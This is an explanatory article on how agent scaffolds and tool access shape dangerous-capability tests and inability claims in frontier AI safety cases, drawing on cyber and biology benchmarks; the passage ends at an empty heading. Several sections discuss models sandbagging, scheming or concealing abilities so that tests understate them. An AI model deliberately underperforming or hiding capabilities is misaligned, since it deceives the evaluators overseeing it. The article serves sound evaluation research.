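# Agent scaffolds and tool access in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

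## Inability claims and why they depend on the scaffold

Developers of advanced AI models test each new model for dangerous capabilities, which are skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could help someone do serious harm. If the model fails the tests, the developer has an argument for releasing it without special protections, because a model that cannot do something dangerous cannot help anyone else do it. An *inability claim* is the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability at a stated level.

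An inability claim is usually part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The UK formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. An AI developer can base a safety case on other arguments, for instance that safeguards will stop anyone from using a capability the model has, or that the model will behave well despite having it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose inability for their *Safety case template for frontier AI* because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and the one developers largely relied on at the time.

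The stated level in the claim is normally a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous capability above which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, quotes one that begins with preliminary tests. If these cannot rule out a hazardous skill, the developer runs deeper tests, using careful prompts, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and tools to avoid underestimating the model. This extra work is called *elicitation*, which means getting a trained model to show the most it can do. The paper gives the policy half marks on this point because the policy lists elicitation methods without relating them to what a real attacker would try.

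### Scaffolds and tools

A language model by itself turns text into text. To attack a test server, it needs a *scaffold*, a program that feeds it context, carries out its actions, returns the results and determines when to stop. A *tool* is anything the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a command line, a code interpreter, a browser or a debugger. The model, its scaffold and its tools together make up an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" tests the scaffold and the model together.

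Many writers say "harness" for scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a field that has adopted new terms faster than it has agreed on their meanings. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades the results. A *native scaffold* is one that a developer builds for its own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

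Evaluators rarely know whether they have found the best scaffold for a model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score they measured and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation. Scaffolds and tools account for part of this gap. A tight limit on how much text the model may produce, or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, can also lower the score.

### From the top claim to the test result

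Goemans and colleagues' template sets out a complete inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result or a document can support each one.

| Level | What the developer claims | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk: it would not strengthen attackers who use known methods, and it poses no risk of novel attacks | The levels below; for novel attacks, monitoring after release and plans for revising the case or taking the model offline |
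| 3 | The system gives no dangerous help in any of the relevant scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target | Risk modelling and outside review |
| 4–5 | The system scores below set thresholds on proxy tasks, and both tasks and thresholds reflect real attacks | Expert judgement and experiments with people |
| 6 | The test set-ups cover the ways in which the attacker might use the system | Expert judgement |
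| 7 | The scores were below the thresholds, and the evaluators did not under-elicit | Test results and independent review |
| 8 | The evaluators tried hard enough, and the model did not hold back | Records of the elicitation work, watch on public leaderboards, fine-tuning |

One scenario shows how the levels connect. The *threat actor*, the person or group whose misuse the claim should rule out, is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models. The target is critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model would not let this person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years in the profession. No evaluator can test that on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system.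 People at each skill level should ideally attempt the same challenges, to show what score an apprentice would get. The developer need only test the easiest dangerous scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones.

The scaffold enters the argument in two places. Near the top, the developer claims that the system would not help attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards", in the wording reproduced by Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Goemans and colleagues define a realistic setting to include the fine-tuning, scaffolding, computing budget and internet access with which people may in practice use the system. Near the bottom, the developer has scores from a few set-ups. Only the premise of adequate elicitation, at levels 7 and 8, connects these scores to every other realistic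 setting. Without that premise, a low score supports a claim only about the evaluators' own set-up.

That premise can fail because the evaluators did too little elicitation, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation, or because the model *sandbagged*, meaning it deliberately underperformed. How much elicitation is needed depends on the threat actor. Modest elicitation may be enough for an amateur, but a well-resourced state might spend between $10 million and $1 billion over several years and use its own scaffolds and private fine-tuning data. For such a state, the template calls for the best known methods. Evaluators should then keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning on a *development set* of tasks reserved for this purpose, and take the final score on a separate *test set*. They should continue until further effort brings little improvement and there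 are no more *spurious failures*, which are failed runs with an easily fixed cause, such as a broken tool. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large gain.

Even when an evaluator is diligent, the evidence may not support an inability claim, for reasons that the safety-case literature calls defeaters. Some people who improve scaffolds keep their improvements private, so evaluators who track public leaderboards will miss them. A state may hold data that no evaluator has, such as a secret database of vulnerabilities. A scheming model might keep sandbagging despite the fine-tuning that evaluators use to expose it. To account for private scaffolds and private data, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, which amount to a *safety buffer* between the measured score and the dangerous level.

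Barrett and colleagues tried to put probabilities on these doubts by having 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a panel of experts over several rounds. The panel gave a probability of 62% to the worry about hidden improvements, 73% to the worry about private data and 19% to the worry about scheming. These figures deserve little weight, since the panel examined no actual model or test. The paper's arithmetic matters more. If a fragment of a safety case has seven independent parts that must all hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. So a developer who is 90% sure of the elicitation can be at most 90% sure of the conclusion, however good the rest of the case is.

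The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests capture the risky capability, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model is not sandbagging. The elicitation gap is another reason for confidence to fall.

### The claim as a maximum

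Let f(m, s) be the success rate of model m on a set of tasks when it runs in scaffold s, tools included. Let T be the threshold, and let S be the set of scaffolds that the threat actor could build, buy or download with the skill, money and time they have. The inability claim is then

max { f(m, s) : s ∈ S } < T

The evaluator has measured f for one scaffold, s₀, or for a few. If s₀ belongs to S, the maximum is at least f(m, s₀), so a score at or above T refutes the claim, since the threat actor could run the same scaffold and get the same result. A score below T proves only that the model falls short with s₀.

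Now write g for the part of the elicitation gap that better scaffolds could close:

g = max { f(m, s) : s ∈ S } − f(m, s₀)

The inability claim holds exactly when g < T − f(m, s₀). The evaluator has measured the right-hand side, and the safety case's arguments about adequate elicitation are meant to show that g is smaller. As the measured score approaches T, this margin shrinks, so an elicitation argument that was good enough for a weak model stops being good enough for a stronger one.

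Fine-tuning changes the model m but not the scaffold s, so if a threat actor can fine-tune, the maximum must also cover altered versions of the model. A safety case also has to specify which m and s it covers, and not every published case does. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, memory and tools.

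Researchers generally agree that failure on a test is weaker evidence about a model's capability than success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having a capability, from performance, showing it, and a failure to perform does not imply a lack of competence. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

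Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible, and *post-training enhancements*, improvements made after the main training such as new scaffolds or fine-tuning, may turn failures into successes. If S contained every scaffold that anyone could ever write, this argument would mean that no evaluation could support an inability claim. An inability claim about misuse is easier to support because S then contains only the scaffolds that a certain kind of person can obtain. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities in the model, but they doubt that current evaluations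 meet this condition.

### Human adversaries and the model itself

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two uses of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or building a scaffold for it. A red team of testers plays the adversary, so it needs to be at least as capable as the people it represents. In Redwood's example, the team is 100 full-time contractors and the adversaries are lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, and both groups can read about any better scaffold that is published.

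*Generalization-bounding elicitation* instead puts a bound on what the model might do by itself when inputs in deployment unlock behaviour that the tests never brought out. The main worry is sandbagging. If a model sandbags, f(m, s) differs between the test and deployment even though s is the same, and a better scaffold may only give the model more tools while it keeps hiding the ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a concealing model can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability, so failed tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. By this argument, stronger elicitation does not help, but changing the evaluator can.

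Scaffold quality thus mostly concerns human-bounding elicitation, and a misuse claim based on scaffolded tests assumes that the model cooperates. Goemans and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable in 2024, when they judged that current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That judgement does not automatically apply to later, stronger models, so their developers have to justify the assumption again.

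In human-bounding elicitation, a red team can match a known group of attackers today, but scaffolds improve after release, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can forecast the improvements, or repeat the tests as scaffolds improve and respond if the scores reach a dangerous level. Repeating the tests protects people only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can't withdraw the model once someone publishes or steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Barnett and Thiergart observe that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators, because they too can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task.

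### Model X

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical Model X on 40 cyber tasks in one scaffold, s₀. The model solves 12 of them (30%), and the threshold is 50%. Because the sample is small, chance could have affected the score noticeably. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 18% to 45%. Even the upper end is below the threshold, so the developer might conclude that Model X lacks the capability.

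The conclusion is sound for s₀. The interval accounts for chance in which 40 tasks of this kind were drawn, but not for the choice of scaffold. Suppose s₀ cuts off long command-line output, and in eight of the 28 failed runs this removed a line the model needed. A repaired scaffold could bring Model X to 20 tasks out of 40, which is the threshold. A larger test would not have revealed the fault. With 120 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%, but all 400 runs would still use the same faulty scaffold.

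The measured score is 20 percentage points, or eight tasks, below the threshold (T − f(m, s₀)). If the developer allows for chance by using the upper end of the interval instead, the gap is about five points, or two tasks. To claim inability, the developer has to give reasons to believe that no scaffold within the threat actor's reach would close the gap.

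## How an agent scaffold works, part by part

The part of Model X's scaffold that returns command output was faulty. Every scaffold has several parts, and a defect in any of them can lower a score even when the model does everything right. The simplest common scaffold is *ReAct*, a loop in which the model reasons, acts, sees the result and repeats. Larger scaffolds mostly add parts to this loop.

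Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a language model has only the text the scaffold puts into its next prompt, with no direct view of the system it is working on and no memory from one step to the next.

### One task through the loop

Suppose one of Model X's 40 tasks is a capture-the-flag challenge on a Linux server. The flag is in one configuration file among thousands of files, and the model has a command line.

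The scaffold first builds a prompt from the task description, general instructions, a list of the tools and the record of earlier steps. A common defect is instructions that suit a different situation. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's native scaffold for coding. People mostly use Codex interactively, but these tests were fully automated. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 still offered to do more work, although there was no user to reply. If Model X similarly stops to ask whether it may open a protected file, nobody answers and the run fails.

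Next, the scaffold sends the prompt to the model and waits for its output. The request may time out, or a length limit may cut the output short before the model has written its command. If the scaffold treats either case as an empty answer, a brief network fault can ruin the whole run.

Model X replies with some reasoning and a command that lists every file on the server. The scaffold has to parse this reply to find the command. If the model doesn't use the format the parser is written for, the command won't run, even if it is correct. A poor scaffold ends the run at this point, while a good one returns an error message that explains the format, so the model loses only one step.

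The scaffold then runs the command, which time limits or software problems can disrupt. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, so the models had to run longer jobs, such as slow searches, in the background and wait for them. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, supplied a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's version and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. Pi and OpenCode also failed to install on some test machines until the evaluators patched them.

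The file listing for Model X's server is thousands of lines long, and the scaffold shortens it before returning it to the model. If the scaffold keeps the first 200 lines and the configuration file is on line 2,000, the model may conclude that the file does not exist. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes this as a trade-off, because full output uses up context and distracts the model, while shortened output may omit evidence the model needs. A scaffold can reduce the risk from shortening by adding a note that the output was cut, with instructions for reading the rest.

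After each step, the scaffold adds the command and its result to the history. On a long task, the history outgrows the *context window*, the most text the model can process at once. If the scaffold deletes the oldest text to make room, it may delete the task instructions or a password the model found early on, and the model may then repeat work or stop working toward the goal.

Finally, the scaffold ends the run when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A tight limit can greatly lower a score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which a small coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had to write missing pieces of a large program. It scored 39.62 with a limit of 10 steps, 63.51 with a limit of 75, and 66.57 without any scaffold. Even a correct submission can be marked wrong. METR found that its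 scoring code had rejected some because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

Scaffolds differ in how their runs tend to fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds, for 100 runs per scaffold. With OpenHands, 14 runs ended in a plausible but wrong solution and 12 ran out of turns. No Goose or OpenCode run ended in a plausible but wrong solution. Their most common failures were what Vats and Golev class as reasoning failures, with 35 runs in Goose and 31 in OpenCode. In the Goose runs, the agent typically got stuck and stopped. Both models showed the same contrast between scaffolds, which suggests that the scaffold caused it. Unequal limits explain some of the other differences, since OpenCode had no cap on turns, only a time limit.

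### What larger scaffolds add

In a plain ReAct loop, the model chooses one action at a time and can stray from the task. Many scaffolds therefore prompt it to write a plan first, and both Codex and Claude Code prompt it to keep a to-do list on long tasks. However, a model can also stick to a bad approach because it is following a plan. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and recognised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

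A single bad action can also ruin a run, for example by using up a limited number of password guesses. METR's *Triframe* scaffold is designed to make this less likely. Before every action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare and rate them. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. This takes many more model calls per action than ReAct, and it helps only if better proposals get higher ratings. When the same model fills all the roles, it may overlook the same problems when rating actions as when proposing them. METR's tests of both designs suggest that the better one depends on the model.

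*Subagents* are separate model runs that the main agent starts for part of a task. Claude Code can use them to search a large codebase or plan the next steps. On Model X's server, a subagent could read the full file listing in its own context window and return a one-paragraph summary, which would keep the main agent's history short. The summary may leave out a file that the main agent needs.

Long histories are also expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the scaffold resends the whole history every time, a run of 100 steps sends about five million tokens in total, because the amount grows with every step:

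1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

To keep the history manageable, a scaffold can delete old command output, replace early steps with a summary, or have the agent write notes to a file and look them up later. Guo and colleagues warn that summaries can omit or distort important details and that an agent may treat outdated notes as current. For example, if Model X notes that a service is off and later switches it on, it may reread the old note and act as if the service were still off.

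Many scaffolds also tell the agent to check its work before submitting. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, tested how much this helps on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in mini-SWE-agent, four times for each method. Without a check, the model solved 44.25% of the tasks. Asking it to criticise and revise its own work raised this to 46.24%, as did asking it to write a program that tests its solution. Checking the solution against a list of the requirements brought no gain. The two-point gains are smaller than the typical variation between runs. Wang and Zhang attribute the weak results to the agent's context, which still contains its reasons for accepting a shortcut, so it accepts the shortcut again on review.

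Before the agent writes any code, their own method has it act as an adviser to the people who set the task and report every place where it decided to depart from the instructions. The agent then returns to its normal role and checks each of these choices against the task description. This raised the average to 50.22%. When they removed the adviser role, the score in a single run fell from 49.6% to 43.4%, about the level without any check. The method's inventors reported this result themselves and tested the adviser role on only one model, but it suggests that an instruction to check one's work can raise the score by several points or not at all, depending on its wording.

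Running tests on finished work may be more reliable than rereading it. Dan and colleagues found that runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and run length held constant. Selection may explain part of this difference, because an agent close to a solution is more likely to have something to test.

### Three kinds of retry

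Evaluators use "retry" to mean running a crashed step again, letting the agent revise its work after feedback, or giving it several independent attempts.

Re-running a crashed step corrects a measurement error. If a request times out, the model has not failed, and an attacker would send the request again. METR added such retries before its tests. Evaluators should fix the rule in advance, because otherwise they may re-run only the failures that surprise them. Dan and colleagues re-ran an attempt once if the infrastructure had killed it or if it had reached the 50-minute limit without passing, and they did this for every model and scaffold. Re-running attempts that reached the limit also gave some genuine failures a second chance. That would be cautious in a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability, because a second chance can only raise the score.

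In any ReAct loop, the agent revises its actions after feedback. For example, Model X tries a password, the server rejects it, and the model tries something else. This becomes questionable when the scaffold passes on information that only the evaluator has, such as the grader's verdict on a submission. Someone who breaks into a server usually finds out at once whether the attack worked, but someone who follows a model's instructions for making a pathogen may find out weeks later or never. The agent should get the same feedback as the threat actor would, because the test understates the danger if the agent gets less and may overstate it if the agent gets more.

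A scaffold can also decide whether to retry, instead of leaving that to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold itself repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left all this work to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 down to zero for two older open models. Some of those zeros may reflect trouble with copying out the records, which a threat actor could do with a short script. A scaffold that does too little can therefore be as misleading as one that does everything when a test is used to claim that a model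 lacks a capability.

The third procedure, several independent attempts, starts the task afresh each time with no memory of earlier runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model can therefore look much more capable when a test allows ten attempts instead of one.

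The formula holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts usually are not. Suppose a model's average success rate across ten tasks is 10%. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about six or seven of them when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, the average is still 10%, but it will solve only one task in the same number of attempts. Most test sets fall in between, so the formula tends to give too high a result when used with the average success rate. Dan and colleagues offer indirect evidence of this. Across their nine combinations of model and scaffold, the choice of task explained about 32% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, so successes clustered on certain tasks.

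A scaffold defect also makes the outcomes of the attempts correlated, because it recurs in every run. Outside the test, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. An evaluator who wants to know the success rate over ten attempts has to measure it by running all ten.

Whether that rate is the relevant one depends on the threat actor. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a programming task in mini-SWE-agent cost about $0.64. The data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' scenario has a budget of $1,000, which would buy roughly 1,500 attempts at that price. Attacks may cost more than programming tasks, but the analyst could still afford more than one attempt. The analyst would also have to recognise a success, which is easy when the model returns a working password but hard when it returns ten different reports of a software flaw and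 only one is correct. A single-attempt score suits an attacker who has only one chance, but a score over many attempts is better for one who can repeat the attack safely and tell when it has worked.

### A hundred lines of code against a full platform

Recent results from coding tasks give only limited support to the idea that a larger scaffold is the safer choice for a test. mini-SWE-agent is roughly 100 lines of Python. It gives the model a command line, runs each command separately and appends every step to a single history. The team behind SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems, uses it to compare language models and describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". OpenHands, by contrast, is a full platform with file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python environment.

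| Model | Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | 64.9% | 70.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | 76.8% | 77.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSWE (113) | 44.25% | 46.90% | Wang and Zhang |

With Opus 4.5, the two scaffolds' scores differed by four problems out of 500. Guo and colleagues collected these figures from public reports whose settings did not always match, so the comparison is not controlled. Wang and Zhang's comparison is cleaner because they ran the same model four times in each scaffold. They found a gap of 2.65 points, which is within the variation between runs, although OpenHands averaged 119 steps per task compared with 49 for mini-SWE-agent, and cost about twice as much. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) also found that the two scaffolds performed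 similarly when Gemini 3 Pro repaired crashes in the Linux kernel.

Size is a poor guide partly because much of a commercial scaffold's code does something other than solve tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that the safety mechanisms in Codex and Claude Code add friction to the agent's actions. It does not establish whether the additional code in such products improves scores under matched conditions.

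The small scaffold sometimes scores lower than larger ones. With Sonnet 4, it was 5.5 points behind OpenHands. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that a still more elaborate scaffold reached 74.6% with the same model, against 72.8% for OpenHands, though the scaffold's developers reported this result and stand to benefit from it. *Terminal Agents* (2026) compared scaffolds on two sets of coding tasks. SWE-agent, the larger scaffold from which mini-SWE-agent descends, led it by about three points on one set and by 17 to 21 points on the other. OpenHands scored higher than mini-SWE-agent on one set and lower on the other.

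In the public results that Guo and colleagues collected for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, a gap of nearly 16 points. Model X was 20 points below its threshold, or about five after allowing for chance. A one-point gap between scaffolds would not overturn the claim that Model X lacks the capability, but a 16-point gap could. The developer cannot tell from the number of lines in the scaffold which gap to expect.

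## How tools change what a model can do in a test

The small scaffold mini-SWE-agent often performs about as well as much larger ones, perhaps because it gives the model a command line. The model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so it can build much of what a larger scaffold provides. Tools also give a model things it cannot get by producing text alone, such as an exact calculation or a look inside a running program. If a threat actor has a useful tool that the evaluator left out, the score will understate what the model can do for that actor.

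### Running code

A language model does arithmetic by writing text, which leads to mistakes, and it cannot confirm that a program works without running it. Code execution gives it exact results and error messages that it can use to correct its work.

Project Naptime was an early demonstration of how tools change what a model can do in a test. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, re-ran two parts of *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* had concluded from low scores that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. In the original tests, the model read the source code of a small program and had to reply at once with an input that would exploit or crash it. The model could not run anything or write out its reasoning. Naptime gave it a code browser, Python, a debugger and a way to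 submit inputs for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

Glazunov and Brand announced a gain of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on buffer overflows, in which an input overruns the memory set aside for it. That figure compares one attempt without the tools to several with them. With equal numbers of attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

| Test | Attempts | Original prompt | Naptime |
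|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Memory corruption | 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Naptime raised scores substantially on the buffer overflow tasks, even with a single attempt. These tasks require steps such as converting a number to its exact binary form, which Python does reliably. With the original prompt, every point came from near misses that earned half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts.

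The memory corruption scores are harder to interpret because Naptime included a detector that turns hidden memory errors into visible crashes. Adding only this detector to the original test doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model had no new tool. The table therefore compares results with and without Naptime when both use the detector. With one attempt, Naptime barely improved the score, but going from one attempt to 20 added 0.40 with Naptime and only 0.10 without it. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from some tasks, the scores for 20 attempts were 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it. Naptime also let the model reason at length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of any gain came from the tools.

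Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 on buffer overflows with 20 attempts, and Glazunov and Brand suspect that small models struggle to chain several tool calls. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when they added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. An evaluator who saw only the 0.26 might have attributed the low score to the model rather than the prompt.

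Naptime's puzzles were much easier than real security research, as Glazunov and Brand stressed. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, later found a flaw in a widely used open-source program, according to a statement from its team quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

More recent evidence from AI research separates the effect of running code from the effect of letting the model decide what to run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared two set-ups on 29 machine-learning competition tasks, with the same models, hardware and six-hour limit. In the first, the model received a summary of the data and wrote a complete script, which the scaffold ran, returning any error for the model to fix. In the second, the model could open files and run code itself. Switching to the second set-up had by far the largest effect in the study,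 and even a relatively weak model, Gemma 4, improved.

The chat set-up already ran the code and reported errors, so execution alone cannot explain the gain. The model probably benefited because it could inspect the data before choosing a method and test parts of a solution. Further additions, such as search procedures and teams of agents, brought no statistically significant improvement. *ResearchGym* (2026) similarly reports that a tool for managing parallel experiments had only a marginal effect, even though such experiments had been the agent's greatest weakness.

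General code execution also gives agents much of what they need in hacking challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced agents' steps and found that, across models and test sets, they exploited flaws by writing and running scripts, except in web challenges.

### A terminal that stays open

A basic command-line tool runs one command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. But some programs, such as debuggers and remote servers, keep waiting for input, and the next input depends on the program's last reply. A persistent terminal keeps such a program running between the model's steps. EnIGMA, a 2024 agent for capture-the-flag challenges, had interactive tools for debugging and for communicating with a server.

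In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), an agent solved 73% of the challenges in InterCode-CTF, a set for beginners, and 61% when the researchers replaced its interactive environment with a static command line. The static version also had just the most basic hacking tools, so interactivity may account for only part of the 12-point difference. The extra tools helped mainly with exploiting flaws, not spotting them.

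Access to a persistent terminal can raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested two models in several scaffolds on 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, counting the best of three attempts. In the standard scaffold, the model reflected, planned and then issued a command. When the researchers sent the commands to a persistent terminal instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. The researchers suggest that the terminal allows more kinds of action but is also harder to use.

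Claude solved one more task and GPT-4o three fewer, so chance could explain both changes. The contrast is somewhat clearer when each challenge is split into guided steps, where Claude rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and GPT-4o fell from 22.5% to 20%. Without guidance, all the agents were limited to 15 steps, and they saw only their last three steps at any time, which left little room for a long exchange with a program.

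These scores are now out of date. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than the company's earlier models on 37 of the 40 challenges, whether it had one, 10 or 30 attempts.

A tool can lower f(m, s), the success rate of a model in one scaffold, as the terminal did for GPT-4o. But making a tool available cannot lower the maximum over all the scaffolds a threat actor could use, because the threat actor can leave the tool out. An inability claim about GPT-4o should therefore start from 17.5%, or from a higher score if another scaffold reaches one. The developer cannot use the 10% score from the terminal just because the terminal looks more powerful.

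### Debuggers and biological design tools

Specialist software lets the model make measurements. A debugger, for instance, pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. *DebugHarness* (2026) tested an agent that repairs security flaws, many of them memory errors. The agent fixed 89.5% of the flaws with its full set of debugging tools, 82.0% with an ordinary debugger alone and 77.0% with no debugger.

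In *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), by contrast, a Python debugger made almost no difference. Agents with a command line solved 56.7% of the tasks with either of two models, and 58.1% and 57.9% when they also had the debugger. A model with a command line can usually inspect a Python program by adding print statements and running it again, so the debugger may have provided little new information. Memory errors are harder to see this way. A specialist tool thus seems to help most when the model has no easy substitute.

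Some agents also ignore the tools they have. *Pdb or Not to Be* cites an earlier experiment in which the agent rarely used its debugger, and *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that the tools agents called often differed from those available. When a new tool doesn't change the score, an evaluator should check the logs to see whether the agent used it before concluding that it is useless to the model.

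In biology, the specialist tools are programs that predict how a change to a protein will affect it. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose such changes in 30 hazardous scenarios and scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. A score of 0 is the average of all the measured variants, and 1 is one standard deviation more dangerous. The models averaged 0.359 in a single answer without tools, 0.407 with one round of tool results, and 0.475 with up to four rounds. The share of proposals in the most dangerous tenth of variants rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%.

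The gains varied widely between models. Models with low initial scores tended to gain more, though some of this is chance, because a model that was unlucky in its first answers is likely to do better in the next ones. Two of the 15 models scored very slightly lower with the tools. Some tools measured a different property from the one the task was about, and some models relied on them anyway and made their proposals worse.

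The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra rounds. Wang and colleagues tried to do so by giving models the same number of rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to use. They also set most models to a low reasoning effort. An evaluator testing a claim that a model lacks a capability would want to repeat the comparison at a higher setting, since a determined threat actor would not choose the low one.

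Two other biology tests measured how well agents perform with tools, but not how much the tools add. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every agent beat the median human expert on three tasks that combined biology and software, though agents were weaker on tasks that required new reasoning about biological data. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the separate steps of a protein design project. On the step that required operating a design program, human experts averaged 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for Kimi K2 and 0.29 for DeepSeek V3.2, both open models.

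The two models' low averages came largely from runs that ended before the model had called any tools. Without those runs, Kimi K2 averaged 0.96 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.97, both above the experts. These higher averages exclude real failures and rest on few runs, which the scores suggest were about five out of ten for Kimi K2 and three out of ten for DeepSeek V3.2. Still, a threat actor who saw the agent stop early would tell it to continue, and a scaffold can do the same automatically. An evaluator who took 0.29 as a measure of skill with the design program would have mistaken early stopping for a lack of ability.

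### Turning intentions into commands

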